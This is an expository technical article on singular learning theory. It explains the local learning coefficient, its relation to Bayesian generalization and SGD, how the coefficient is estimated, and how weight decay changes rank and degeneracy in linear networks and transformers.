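# How weight decay, normalization, low precision and pruning change which solutions neural networks learn

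## How training chooses among solutions with equal loss

An artificial neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training changes these numbers to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit the training data. A minimum is a setting of the weights from which no small change lowers the loss. Most modern networks have more weights than their training data can determine, so the same network has many minima with equal, often near-zero, training loss. Networks at different minima can compute different functions. Two of them can agree on every training example but disagree on a new one, and we can't use the training loss to choose between them.

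Four common engineering choices affect which minimum of the loss a network reaches in training. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. A normalization layer rescales the signals inside a network to a standard size. Quantization restricts the weights to a small set of values, so that each weight needs few bits. Pruning sets some weights, or whole neurons, to zero. Engineers adopted these methods mainly to curb overfitting, stabilize training or save memory and time, but all four also alter the loss landscape, the surface formed by plotting the loss for every setting of the weights.

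The most important property of the loss landscape here is degeneracy, the extent to which the weights can move away from a solution while the loss stays nearly the same. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for Bayesian statistics, provides an exact measure of degeneracy.

### Degeneracy as a volume

Take a minimum w* and a small ball of weight settings around it. For a tolerance ε, let V(ε) be the volume of those settings in the ball whose loss exceeds the loss at w* by less than ε. As ε shrinks to zero, this volume follows the law

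V(ε) ~ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant, m is a positive whole number called the multiplicity, and λ is the local learning coefficient, or LLC. The loss in this definition is the population loss, the average over the whole distribution of possible data. Watanabe defined the coefficient for a whole model, and Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted it to the surroundings of one solution. A lower λ means that the volume shrinks more slowly as the tolerance tightens, so the solution is more degenerate. They also read λ in bits: halving an already small tolerance costs about λ more bits of precision in the weights, which ties the coefficient to how far one can compress a network.

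Five small examples show how the law works. The weights range from −1 to 1, and a direction counts as flat if the second derivative of the loss along it is zero.

| Loss | Volume with loss below ε | λ | m | Flat directions at the origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1 | 0 of 1 |
| w⁴ | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1 | 1 of 1 |
| w₁² + w₂² | πε | 1 | 1 | 0 of 2 |
| w₁², with w₂ unused | 4ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1 | 1 of 2 |
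| w₁²w₂² | 2ε^(1/2) log(1/ε) + 4ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 2 | 2 of 2 |

The first four rows follow from elementary geometry. The condition w² < ε describes an interval of length 2√ε, w₁² + w₂² < ε describes a disc of area πε, and w₁² < ε describes a strip. For w₁²w₂² the condition is |w₁w₂| < √ε, which describes a cross-shaped region whose arms narrow away from the center. With δ = √ε, the part of this region in one quarter of the square has area δ + ∫_δ^1 (δ/x) dx = δ(1 + log 1/δ). Multiplying by four gives the entry in the table, and the multiplicity is 2 because of the logarithm.

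Two counts give bounds on λ without measuring volumes. λ is at least half the number of curved directions, and at most half of d minus the dimension of the set of minima, where d is the number of weights. It never exceeds d/2, the value for an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum. The lower bound is exact for w², the disc and the strip. For w⁴ and w₁²w₂² it is zero, which is too low because a direction can be flat to second order and still rise at fourth order. The upper bound can be too high. For w⁴ it is 1/2, because there is no direction along which the loss is exactly constant, but λ is 1/4.

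Sharpness, unlike λ, measures the curvature of the loss at a solution, usually as the largest eigenvalue or the trace of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The losses w² and 100w² have the same λ, but the second is a hundred times sharper and has a tenth of the volume at every tolerance. At a bowl-shaped minimum, curvature affects the volume through the constant c, while λ stays at d/2. At a degenerate minimum, the determinant of the Hessian is zero, and *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) points out that the second-order formula for the volume fails. Lau and colleagues also prove that a smooth, invertible change of variables never changes λ. It can change sharpness, and this objection to sharpness is strongest for networks with normalization layers.

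### Free energy and the error on new data

Volume matters because Bayesian learning weighs whole regions of weights. A Bayesian learner starts from a prior φ(w), a probability distribution over weight settings. After n data points each setting has a posterior probability proportional to φ(w) exp(−nLₙ(w)), where Lₙ is the training loss, here the average negative log likelihood. The free energy of a region is minus the logarithm of the total over that region, and for a neighborhood of w* it comes to

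Fₙ = −log ∫ φ(w) exp(−nLₙ(w)) dw ≈ nLₙ(w*) + λ log n.

The second term comes from the volume law. Settings whose loss is well over 1/n above the minimum contribute almost nothing to the integral, so it is roughly exp(−nLₙ(w*)) times V(1/n). Apart from a power of log n, V(1/n) shrinks like n^(−λ), so its negative logarithm contributes the term λ log n. The region with the lowest free energy holds the most posterior probability. If two solutions have equal loss, the region around the one with the lower λ therefore holds more posterior probability once n is large. *Patterning* (2026) describes this principle using Watanabe's term, internal model selection.

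When two solutions have different losses, which one is favored depends on the amount of data. Suppose solution A has no excess loss and λ = 50, while solution B has an excess loss of 0.01 and λ = 20. B has the lower free energy as long as 0.01n is less than 30 log n, which holds up to about n = 31,000. At n = 1,000 the free energies are 345 for A and 148 for B; at n = 100,000 they are 576 and 1,230. The switch is abrupt because free energy is a logarithm of probability. At n = 30,000 the odds are about 10,000 to 1 in favor of B, and at n = 32,000 they are more than 6,000 to 1 in favor of A. The terms that the formula leaves out would move the crossing point somewhat, but the switch would still be abrupt.

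The same coefficient also appears in a Bayesian learner's expected generalization error, which is its expected loss on new data beyond the lowest loss the model can reach. Watanabe proved that this error is λ/n to leading order, and *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) gives the formula in this form. Free energy adds up the losses on all the data so far, so the expected loss on the next point is the expected increase from Fₙ to Fₙ₊₁. The λ log n term contributes about λ/n to that increase.

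Even an exact Bayesian learner can favor the solution that predicts worse, as the two solutions above show. A learner confined to A has an expected error of 50/n, and one confined to B has 0.01 + 20/n. These are equal at n = 3,000, and beyond that A predicts better. But between 3,000 and 31,000 data points, nearly all the posterior probability lies on B, because the free energy includes the errors on early data points, where B did better.

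The λ/n result rests on several assumptions. Predictions are averaged over the posterior, not made by one trained network. The training and test data are independent draws from the same fixed distribution, so the theorem does not cover out-of-distribution generalization, which is performance on data that differ systematically from the training data. The loss must be analytic, which is a strong form of smoothness. Networks with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative signals with zero, violate this assumption. The weights lie in a bounded region. Either the model can represent the true distribution exactly or a weaker technical condition on the variance of the loss holds. The number of weights stays fixed as n goes to infinity.

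### Gradient descent is not Bayesian sampling

Practitioners train networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a variant of it. At each step, the algorithm computes the slope of the loss on a small random batch of examples and moves the weights slightly downhill. Training produces a single setting of the weights rather than a distribution over settings. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, states that singular learning theory is exact for Bayesian learning but does not apply directly to SGD. It also cites work that derives SGD as an approximation of a Bayesian update rule.

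Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with random noise of equal strength in every direction, is the usual link between SGD and Bayesian inference. If it runs long enough, the weights it visits follow the posterior. Smith and Le (2017) showed in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* that SGD would do the same if the noise from its random batches were the same everywhere and equal in all directions. Real batch noise has neither property. Near a minimum, it tends to be proportional to the Hessian, so it is strong in steep directions and absent in flat ones.

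The loss w₁²w₂² is zero along both coordinate axes, and its most degenerate minimum is the origin, where they cross. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, worked out how Langevin dynamics behaves on these axes when the learning rate is small. On the w₁ axis, noise keeps moving w₂ slightly away from zero. The valley is narrower far from the origin, so the same movement raises the loss more there, and the gradient pushes w₁ inward. Averaged over the fast fluctuations in w₂, this push is −1/w₁, which grows without limit near the origin, and the weights end up trapped there. If the loss is w₁⁴w₂² instead, the weights leave the w₁ axis, where λ = 1/2, and stay on the w₂ axis, where λ = 1/4. Larsson extends the pattern to analytic losses in general, though without a full proof that the process converges to the limit he describes. The argument also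 requires noise of equal strength in all directions. Larsson says his methods do not cover noise proportional to the Hessian, which he considers a case of particular interest.

The analogy between SGD and the Bayesian posterior can fail when batch noise vanishes along a valley of minima. *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* (2024) reports simulations of SGD on loss landscapes with one or two weights. In one landscape, a valley that is curved in the direction across it leads to a more degenerate point. Batch noise pushes the weights across the valley, the gradient returns them slightly closer to the degenerate point, and the runs zigzag toward it, much as the posterior would concentrate there. In another landscape, the valley is flat to second order in both directions. Batch noise vanishes on the valley floor, so the runs stop wherever they reach it. They stay spread along the valley even though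 no barrier blocks them, while the posterior for the same problem moves toward the most degenerate point as data accumulate. These simulations are much simpler than a real network, but the mechanism does not depend on the number of weights, because SGD cannot explore flat directions in which its noise disappears.

Training time is another obstacle. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) points out that the result can depend on whether the noise is taken to zero before or after the training time is taken to infinity. Without noise, gradient descent can stay forever in a solution that a slightly noisy process would eventually leave.

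Batch noise can also favor simple solutions. *Stochastic Collapse* (2023) reports that SGD often drives networks toward smaller subnetworks, in which some neurons have vanished or become copies of one another. The structure of the noise causes this, whereas a Bayesian account would favor many of the same degenerate solutions because of the volume of low-loss weights.

The correspondence looks better in experiments on whole networks than these toy cases suggest. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard and colleagues (2020) estimated how often SGD arrives at a given function that fits the training set, and found that this correlated strongly with the function's Bayesian probability across a range of architectures and datasets. They concluded that good generalization comes mainly from the map from weights to functions, which gives simple functions far more weight settings, and that SGD contributes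 only second-order differences, which depend on its hyperparameters. This limits how much tuning the optimizer can achieve, but normalization, rounding and pruning can still influence training by changing the map itself.

*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) models the late stage of SGD as slow diffusion through a porous material. In this theory, the local distribution of solutions is the posterior, corrected for how easily SGD can reach each region. Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained many identical small networks on a toy classification problem, grouped the solutions into clusters, and compared each cluster's share with its share of samples from an approximate posterior. SGD concentrated on a cluster that the posterior did not favor, but with the correction the two distributions almost coincided. They chose a length scale in the correction by comparing the theory with the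 observed runs, which makes the match weaker evidence for the theory. The theory also assumes that SGD settles into a steady state, and it does not cover adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which engineers use to train most language models.

Researchers also dispute what λ would explain even if SGD were a perfect sampler. Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, accepts the comparison between SGD and Bayesian sampling (he co-authored the study by Mingard and colleagues) but denies that a low λ implies a simple function. Suppose a network computes (1 + b³)x, where b is its only weight. If the true function is x, the loss near b = 0 behaves like b⁶ and λ is 1/6. If the true function is zero, the loss near b = −1 is quadratic and λ is 1/2. By this measure, the zero function is more complex than x. Daniel Murfet, one of the researchers who introduced the LLC, conceded the general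 point in the discussion under Skalse's post. He replied that λ measures how hard it is to refine a nearly correct solution within a given model, not how short a description the function has. He thinks the theory comes close to explaining how a model with too many parameters can generalize at all, but does not explain why neural networks do so on natural data. Skalse expects a low λ and simplicity to go together in real networks, but he treats this as a further assumption that the theory does not supply.

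In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob objects to relying on the limit of infinite data, because a tiny change to the loss can remove an exact degeneracy. Adding 0.0001w² to the loss w⁴ raises λ from 1/4 to 1/2, yet for any tolerance ε well above 10⁻⁸ the volume still shrinks like ε^(1/4). With n data points, the tolerance that matters is about 1/n, so the true exponent would not show until n reached roughly a hundred million. The errors can be far larger with millions of weights. Vaintrob finds that the asymptotic formula mispredicts the free energy of an exact Bayesian learner in two problems, modular addition and factoring a matrix into smaller ones. He still considers measurements of λ in real networks informative. In his view, they describe the landscape at the scale of the measurement, whether or not it has an exact singularity.

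The evidence suggests that SGD often moves toward more degenerate solutions, as the theory predicts. This does not mean that SGD will find the most degenerate solution, or that a setting that lowers λ will necessarily improve predictions.

### Estimating the coefficient in a trained network

Exact values of λ are available for few models. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that always finishes for models with two parameters, and for deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several weight matrices in a row and have no other operations, there is a formula. Everything else requires estimation. The method of Lau and colleagues perturbs the trained weights w* with noise and records how much the loss rises. More precisely, it draws weights from the distribution proportional to

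exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

and computes λ̂ = nβ (average of Lₙ(w) − Lₙ(w*)). The number β is an inverse temperature, which theory sets to 1/log n, and γ is the strength of a spring that holds the samples near w*. The formula works because the average rise in loss under such noise is about λ/(nβ). For a loss of w² the samples follow a bell curve with an average w² of 1/(2nβ), which gives λ̂ = 1/2, and the same calculation for w⁴ gives 1/4.

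To save computation, researchers draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each small step combines a gradient computed on a random batch, the pull of the spring, and added noise. Lau and colleagues used SGLD to recover the known coefficients of deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights. Furman and Lau compared it with a slower method that uses the full dataset. On a ReLU network with two hidden layers of twenty neurons, the two methods' estimates agreed almost exactly for datasets from 100 to 100,000 examples.

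The estimate still depends on the temperature and the spring. The temperature sets the scale at which the method probes the loss landscape. With 50,000 training examples, nβ is about 4,600, so the method would give roughly 1/4 for the slightly perturbed w⁴ above, whose exact coefficient is 1/2. With the spring, the estimate for a direction with loss aw² is nβa/(2nβa + γ) instead of 1/2, so directions with a curvature well below γ/(nβ) contribute almost nothing to it. A stiff spring therefore makes a solution look more degenerate than it is. Hitchcock and Hoogland acknowledge that the theorem justifying the estimator does not cover a Gaussian spring, because such a spring does not confine the weights to a bounded region.

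Whether SGLD samples the right distribution is the least settled question. The standard proofs that it does require the gradient to grow no faster than linearly, and Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that deep linear networks with more than one layer break this condition. They therefore tested five samplers against exact coefficients, including at points of different degeneracy within the same network. Every sampler gave accurate averages at some step size, but a considerable share of plain SGLD runs diverged at those same step sizes. SGLD also underestimated λ at the most degenerate points but was accurate at more typical ones, which would exaggerate the difference between a degenerate solution and an ordinary one. A variant that adapts its step size to each weight did better. In a small language model, where no true value is available, plain SGLD with too large a step could return plausible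 but wrong numbers without any visible sign of error.

The estimator also assumes that training has reached a minimum. In *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, Cai (2026) considers a loss that is a plain slope, with no minimum. The noisy samples move downhill, so their average loss falls below the starting value and the estimate is negative, by an amount that depends on the strength of the spring. An alternative estimator uses the variance of the loss and so doesn't need the starting value, but the random batches add noise to it. In Cai's experiments on a small image classifier, that noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected estimate at one point in training.

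For these reasons, a single LLC value from a large network means little by itself. Comparisons are more reliable if architecture, data and sampler settings stay fixed. Lau and colleagues compared LLC estimates this way for ResNet18, an image classifier. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each led to a lower estimated LLC and higher test accuracy, although training loss had fallen to zero in most runs.

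### Geometry, function and improvement

Three claims about a setting each need their own evidence: that it changes the geometry of the loss, that it changes the function the network learns, and that the new function is better. Deep linear networks show that the geometry can change while the best function stays the same. With a single matrix, and inputs that vary in every direction, the loss of a regression task has one isolated minimum. A product of several matrices of the same size can express exactly the same functions, but its minima are not isolated, because a change to one matrix can be undone in the next. If the target matrix has less than full rank, λ can also differ from one minimum to another. A lower λ or a lower sharpness is therefore evidence only about the geometry of the loss.

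Showing that the function has changed requires comparing outputs on inputs outside the training set, where solutions with equal loss can differ. Whether the change is an improvement depends on the standard, which could be lower error on new data from the same source, better behavior on data of a different kind, or an internal structure that people find easier to read. A network can improve by one of these standards and get worse by another. A correlation between two measurements also does not establish the cause. In the ResNet18 experiments, accuracy rose as the LLC fell, but the learning rate, batch size and momentum affect much else in training besides degeneracy, and the experiments did not vary degeneracy while holding the rest fixed.

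## How weight decay reshapes the set of solutions

In plain gradient descent, weight decay has the same effect as adding a penalty μ‖w‖² to the loss, where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The gradient of the penalty is 2μw, so each step with learning rate η subtracts an extra 2ημw from the weights. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) describes the standard justification as Bayesian. A learner with a Gaussian prior centered on zero finds the most probable weights by minimizing a loss with this kind of penalty. This equivalence holds for any single dataset, but as the dataset grows, the penalty can change λ while the prior cannot.

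### A fixed prior and a growing penalty

A Gaussian prior with variance σ² adds ‖w‖²/(2σ²) to nLₙ(w) in the exponent of the posterior. This added term does not grow with n, so the prior's bounded contribution to the free energy becomes negligible next to nLₙ(w*) and λ log n as n increases. According to Lau and colleagues, the prior drops out of the leading terms and leaves λ unchanged if it is positive at w*.

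A penalty is part of the average loss, so it enters the exponent as nμ‖w‖². This is equivalent to a Gaussian prior whose variance, 1/(2nμ), shrinks as data accumulate. With 50,000 examples, a prior of variance 1 corresponds to μ = 0.00001. Setting μ = 0.0005 instead gives a variance of 0.02, or 0.002 with ten times the data. Because the penalty term grows in proportion to n, as the total loss on the data does, a fixed μ can move or remove minima however large n becomes.

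### A network with two weights

A network with one input, one linear hidden unit and one output computes abx, where x is the input and a and b are the weights. If the correct output is x and x² averages 1, the loss is (1 − ab)². Every point on the curve ab = 1 is a minimum, and λ is 1/2 at each of them, because the loss rises quadratically as the weights move off the curve and stays constant along it. Sharpness, measured by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, varies along the curve. It equals 2(a² + b²), which is 4 at a = b = 1 and about 200 at a = 10, b = 0.1, although both points give the same function.

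With the penalty, the loss becomes

(1 − ab)² + μ(a² + b²).

Its derivatives are zero where μa = b(1 − ab) and μb = a(1 − ab). Multiplying the first equation by a and the second by b gives a² = b². Opposite signs would contradict the first equation, so either both weights are zero or a = b and a² = 1 − μ. For μ between 0 and 1, the only minima are two points near the old curve, a = b = √(1 − μ) and a = b = −√(1 − μ), and the origin is a saddle point.

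The Hessian of the penalized loss at these minima has eigenvalues 4(1 − μ), in the direction that changes ab, and 4μ, along the old valley. Both are positive, so each minimum is an ordinary bowl and λ is 1. At μ = 1 the two minima merge at the origin, where the loss rises only at fourth order along the line a = b. For larger μ, the network collapses and outputs zero for every input.

| μ | Minima | Product ab | Data loss | λ of the penalized loss |
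|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the curve ab = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0.01 | a = b = ±0.995 | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| 0.5 | a = b = ±0.707 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | the origin | 0 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 2 | the origin | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Weight decay thus makes the penalized loss less degenerate, but it also leads to a flatter point on the data loss, which is the loss without the penalty. At μ = 0.01, the solution lies next to a = b = 1, the least sharp point of the old curve, and the largest curvature of the data loss there is 3.94. A claim that weight decay raises or lowers degeneracy is incomplete unless it specifies the loss. In this example, the learned function changes only from x to 0.99x, which is slightly worse.

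A Bayesian learner with a fixed prior would keep assigning probability along the whole curve. Changing variables from a and b to ab and log a preserves area. More data determine ab more precisely but carry no information about log a. The prior favors a = b = 1, but the posterior's spread along the curve is the same after a million examples as after a hundred thousand. Under a fixed penalty, that spread shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nμ).

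The higher exponent applies only when the tolerance ε is small. When ε is well above μ, the penalty barely affects the valley near a = b = 1, and the volume there still shrinks like ε^(1/2). Vaintrob's objection to exact exponents therefore applies here too.

### Decay in AdamW

Most language-model training uses AdamW, in which weight decay is not the gradient of a penalty. The underlying method, Adam, divides each weight's averaged gradient m by √v, a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, write the AdamW update in two parts,

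w′ = wₜ − η m/(√v + κ), then wₜ₊₁ = w′ − ημwₜ,

where κ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If an engineer put an L2 penalty, a penalty on the squared weights, into the loss instead, Adam would divide the penalty's gradient by √v as well, and weights with large gradients would shrink less. AdamW shrinks every weight by the same fraction. The two parts of the update cancel where the slope of the loss is about −μ√v w, so AdamW acts roughly like a penalty that is stronger for weights with larger gradients.

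Kobayashi and colleagues analyze the case in which AdamW converges completely and each gradient settles at a constant value. No weight can then exceed 1/μ in absolute value, and weights far below that bound end up where an L2 penalty of strength κμ/2 would put them. Their language-model experiments use μ = 0.1 and κ = 10⁻⁸, which makes that strength only 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. This case shows that AdamW and an L2 penalty can share solutions, but it is a poor guide to how strongly AdamW regularizes in practice, because real runs stop while gradients are still noisy and √v is far larger than κ.

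### Why a product of matrices loses rank

When the weights are matrices instead of single numbers, the same penalty can change the learned function a great deal. Any matrix W can be written as USVᵀ, where U and V have perpendicular unit vectors as columns and S is diagonal. The diagonal entries of S are the singular values of W. The rank of W is the number of nonzero singular values, which is also the number of independent directions in its output. The nuclear norm ‖W‖_* is the sum of the singular values.

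Suppose that a network stores W as a product ABᵀ and that weight decay acts on A and B separately. With ‖A‖² for the sum of the squared entries of A, and Tr for the sum of the diagonal entries,

‖W‖_* = Tr(UᵀABᵀV) ≤ ‖A‖ ‖B‖ ≤ ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²).

The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, and the second follows from (‖A‖ − ‖B‖)² ≥ 0. Both become equalities if the factors are balanced, with A = U√S and B = V√S. The smallest penalty for representing W is therefore 2μ‖W‖_*, so penalizing the squared entries of the factors amounts to penalizing the sum of the singular values of their product.

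For two single weights with product p, the penalized loss reduces to (1 − p)² + 2μ|p|, which has its minimum at p = 1 − μ, as before. The slope of |p| stays the same size as p approaches zero, so when the signal in the data is weak enough, the minimum is at p = 0. If the network stored p as one weight, the loss would be (1 − p)² + μp² and its minimum would be at p = 1/(1 + μ), which is never zero.

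Kobayashi and colleagues solve the matrix case for a two-layer linear network whose inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Each singular value s of the target matrix becomes s − μ if s is larger than μ, the strength of the penalty, and zero otherwise. With target values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, a penalty of μ = 0.5 leaves 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, so the rank drops from 5 to 3. If the network were a single matrix, the same penalty would shrink all five values by a third and leave the rank at 5. In their simulation with these five target values, each learned singular value fell linearly to zero as the penalty grew.

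They also prove that, for any differentiable loss, the local minima of the penalized loss in A and B correspond to local minima of the loss with a nuclear-norm penalty on W, among matrices whose rank the factors can represent. The penalty also has an effect before training converges. In the limit of very small gradient steps, the data loss does not change AᵀA − BᵀB, and decay shrinks this difference exponentially at a rate proportional to μ. Without decay the difference stays constant, so in the two-weight network the starting values of a and b determine where on the curve training ends. The proof assumes that the factors stay bounded. With noise and momentum, the difference falls only to a level that depends on the noise, and the theorem does not cover AdamW.

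### Rank and the learning coefficient

Low rank can in turn lower λ. Miki Aoyagi and Watanabe derived an exact formula for two-layer linear networks, and Lau and colleagues quote Aoyagi's later extension to any depth. If both factors are k × k matrices and the matrix that generated the data has rank r, the formula reduces to

λ = r(2k − r)/2 + 3(k − r)²/8,

plus 1/8 if k − r is odd. The first term is half the number of independent ways in which a matrix of rank r can vary within that rank. The second comes from the unused part of the factors, whose product has to stay close to zero. For k = 10, λ is 50 at rank 10, 47 at rank 5 and 37.5 at rank 0.

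Halving the rank from 10 to 5 thus lowers λ by only 6%. The reduction is larger for long, thin factors such as those in language models. For two factors of size 2,048 × 128, the general two-layer formula gives a λ of about 254,000 at rank 128 and 192,000 at rank 64, which is 24% less.

The formula gives the lowest coefficient among minima with zero excess loss, but other such minima can have higher ones. For example, if the target is zero and k is 10, A = B = 0 has λ = 37.5, while a solution with B = 0 and A of full rank has λ = 50. Balanced factors have no unused directions in either matrix, so weight decay leads toward minima with the lowest coefficient.

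This argument requires the target to have low rank. If decay removes a direction present in the target, the solution is no longer a minimum of the data loss. The formula does not describe such a solution, and the network predicts worse along the missing direction.

### Attention matrices in trained transformers

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, contain many such products. In each attention head, the product of the query and key matrices governs how strongly one position in a text draws on another, and the product of the value and projection matrices governs what information it receives. The attention scores pass through softmax, a nonlinear function, but the matrices in each pair multiply each other directly, so the nuclear-norm argument applies to both products.

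Kobayashi and colleagues trained transformers with 125 million parameters on the Pile, a large text collection, and varied the decay only in the attention layers. They measured pseudo-rank, the fraction of singular values, counted from the largest, needed to reach 95% of their sum. Pseudo-rank fell for both products as decay increased, and even μ = 0.1, a common value for large models, reduced it noticeably compared with no decay. They found the same pattern in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet and in a two-layer model that had to recall paired symbols. In the recall model, the factors also became balanced, and stronger decay balanced them faster. Since the experiments held the other layers' decay fixed, they are good evidence that decay causes the reduction in rank.

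Lower rank did not reliably mean better predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues report perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better. With a decay of 0.1 in the feed-forward layers, perplexity was 11.72 without attention decay, 11.67 at an attention decay of 0.1 and 11.70 at 0.25, with standard errors of 0.02 to 0.03. Feed-forward decay had a larger effect, as raising it from 0 to 0.25, with attention decay at 0.1, lowered perplexity from 11.92 to 11.52.

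The researchers also found that in Llama 2, an already trained language model with 7 billion parameters, the rows of the query and key matrices have nearly matching norms, and the nuclear norm of each query-key product almost equals the average of the factors' squared norms. The theory predicts both patterns for a network trained with weight decay, but there was no version of the model trained without it for comparison.

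Han and colleagues repeated the rank measurement at a larger scale, training OLMo-2 models with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens at eleven decay values from 0 to 1. Rank again fell steadily as decay rose, but at 0.1 the attention matrices were still close to full rank. At 1.0 the rank of the query-key product had roughly halved, while that of the value-projection product had barely changed. In their Llama-2 models, the rank of the value-projection product stayed almost constant up to a decay of 1.0 and then collapsed, and performance dropped sharply.

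Differences in accumulated decay probably explain much of the disagreement at 0.1. Each AdamW step shrinks a weight by the fraction ημ, so the total decay depends on the learning rate η and the number of steps as well as on μ. The published settings imply about 100,000 steps for the 125-million-parameter models and about 14,000 for OLMo-2, which also had a lower learning rate. At μ = 0.1, decay alone would shrink a weight to about 0.4% of its starting value in the 125-million-parameter models, but only to about 73% in OLMo-2. At μ = 1.0, the OLMo-2 figure would be about 4%. Without the training schedule, it is therefore hard to tell from μ how strongly weight decay favors low rank.

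In OLMo-2, lower rank accompanied better predictions up to a point. Validation loss was lowest at a decay of 0.6, where the query-key rank was already reduced. But when Han and colleagues trained the same architecture on seven times as much data, the loss was lower at a decay of 0.1 (2.609) than at 0.3 (2.621) or 1.0 (2.706), although stronger decay improved the models' results after fine-tuning. They describe the link between rank and performance as correlational because changing decay alters many other properties of a network.

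### Measuring the learning coefficient under decay

Lau and colleagues estimated the LLC of ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. They penalized the squared weights at six strengths from 0 to 0.1 and trained five networks at each strength. One series used SGD with momentum for 15,000 steps, and another used SGD without momentum for 50,000. In both, the estimated LLC was lower when the penalty was stronger. They computed the estimates on the original loss without the penalty, so the estimates exclude the extra curvature that a penalty adds, which raised λ from 1/2 to 1 in the two-weight network.

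The drawback of this choice is that the estimator should be applied at a minimum, and a solution to the penalized problem is generally not at a minimum of the data loss. In the two-weight network with μ = 0.01, the solution lies 0.0001 above the valley floor, and the sampled weights move down to the floor. With nβ at 4,600, the estimate would be about 0.5 − 4,600 × 0.0001 = 0.04 instead of 0.5. With a slightly larger μ it would be negative, as in Cai's example of a plain slope. The ResNet18 trend may reflect a real increase in degeneracy, but the same bias could account for some of it. Repeating the measurement after training briefly without the penalty would help separate the two effects. ResNet18 also contains normalization layers, which change what the size of a weight means.

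*Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) reports a much larger difference in a tiny network that had grokked, meaning that it began to generalize long after it had fitted its training data. The estimate, which varied only one block of weights, differed thirtyfold between a version trained with SGD and one trained with AdamW. The paper attributes this gap to the contrast between a dense solution without weight decay and a compressed one. Because the optimizer also changed, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of weight decay.

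### Flat minima without decay

In the two-weight network, decay led to the flattest part of the valley, but image classifiers can reach flatter solutions with less decay. Yang, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes*, trained ResNet18 networks of many widths on CIFAR-10 with different amounts of decay. Wide networks with little decay had an extremely small Hessian trace, which indicates flatness. Yang and colleagues point out that weight decay usually improves generalization, and conclude that local measures such as sharpness alone cannot predict test accuracy.

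The type of loss explains why this can happen. Classifiers usually minimize cross-entropy, which for two classes is log(1 + e^(−z)) on an example where z is the network's score in favor of the correct class. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, it can lower this loss further by increasing its weights, which raises the scores. The second derivative with respect to z is about e^(−z) for large z, so it falls from about 5 × 10⁻⁵ at z = 10 to 2 × 10⁻⁹ at z = 20, although the classification is the same. A network trained without weight decay can therefore have a very flat loss simply because it is very confident. The squared loss (1 − ab)² differs because it reaches its minimum at a finite product, ab = 1.

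Part of the result could also come from how Yang and colleagues define the loss, which includes the penalty. If their Hessian includes it too, the penalty adds 2μ to the trace for each weight, or about 11,000 in total for a ResNet18 of standard width at μ = 0.0005. Reducing decay would then lower the trace even if the shape of the data loss stayed the same.

### Weight decay as a change in the learning rate

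The penalized loss may not explain what weight decay does in practice. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with the same decay but different initial learning rates, then continued every run at the same low rate. The runs ended with equal training loss and equal weight norm, and therefore equal penalized loss, but those that started with large learning rates had the lowest test error.

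D'Angelo and colleagues propose that decay matters here because it keeps the weights from growing and the cross-entropy from falling to zero. At a large learning rate, the noise from random batches then persists, and they conjecture that it steers training toward networks whose outputs are less sensitive to small changes in the weights. On Tiny ImageNet, another image dataset, test error depended mainly on the product ημ and was lowest near 0.005. The conjecture relies on several approximations and is unproven, but it explains a difference that the penalized loss cannot.

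Language models usually see each piece of training text about once, which leaves little room for overfitting. D'Angelo and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on web text for 50,000 steps and found almost no gap between training and validation loss, even without weight decay. Decay values of 0.1 and 0.3 still lowered the final training loss.

Their explanation starts from the direction of the weight vector. If s is the sign of the gradient, a simple stand-in for Adam's update, then one step gives

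wₜ₊₁ = (1 − ημ)wₜ − ηs.

Dividing by the length of wₜ shows that each step changes the direction of the weights by an amount proportional to η/‖wₜ‖, the effective learning rate. Decay keeps ‖wₜ‖ small, so each step turns the weights further. A higher effective rate helps the network move away from its random starting point sooner but leaves more noise in the weights. This fits the observed loss curves, in which the runs with decay have higher loss for much of training and overtake the others near the end, when the schedule lowers the learning rate and the noise subsides.

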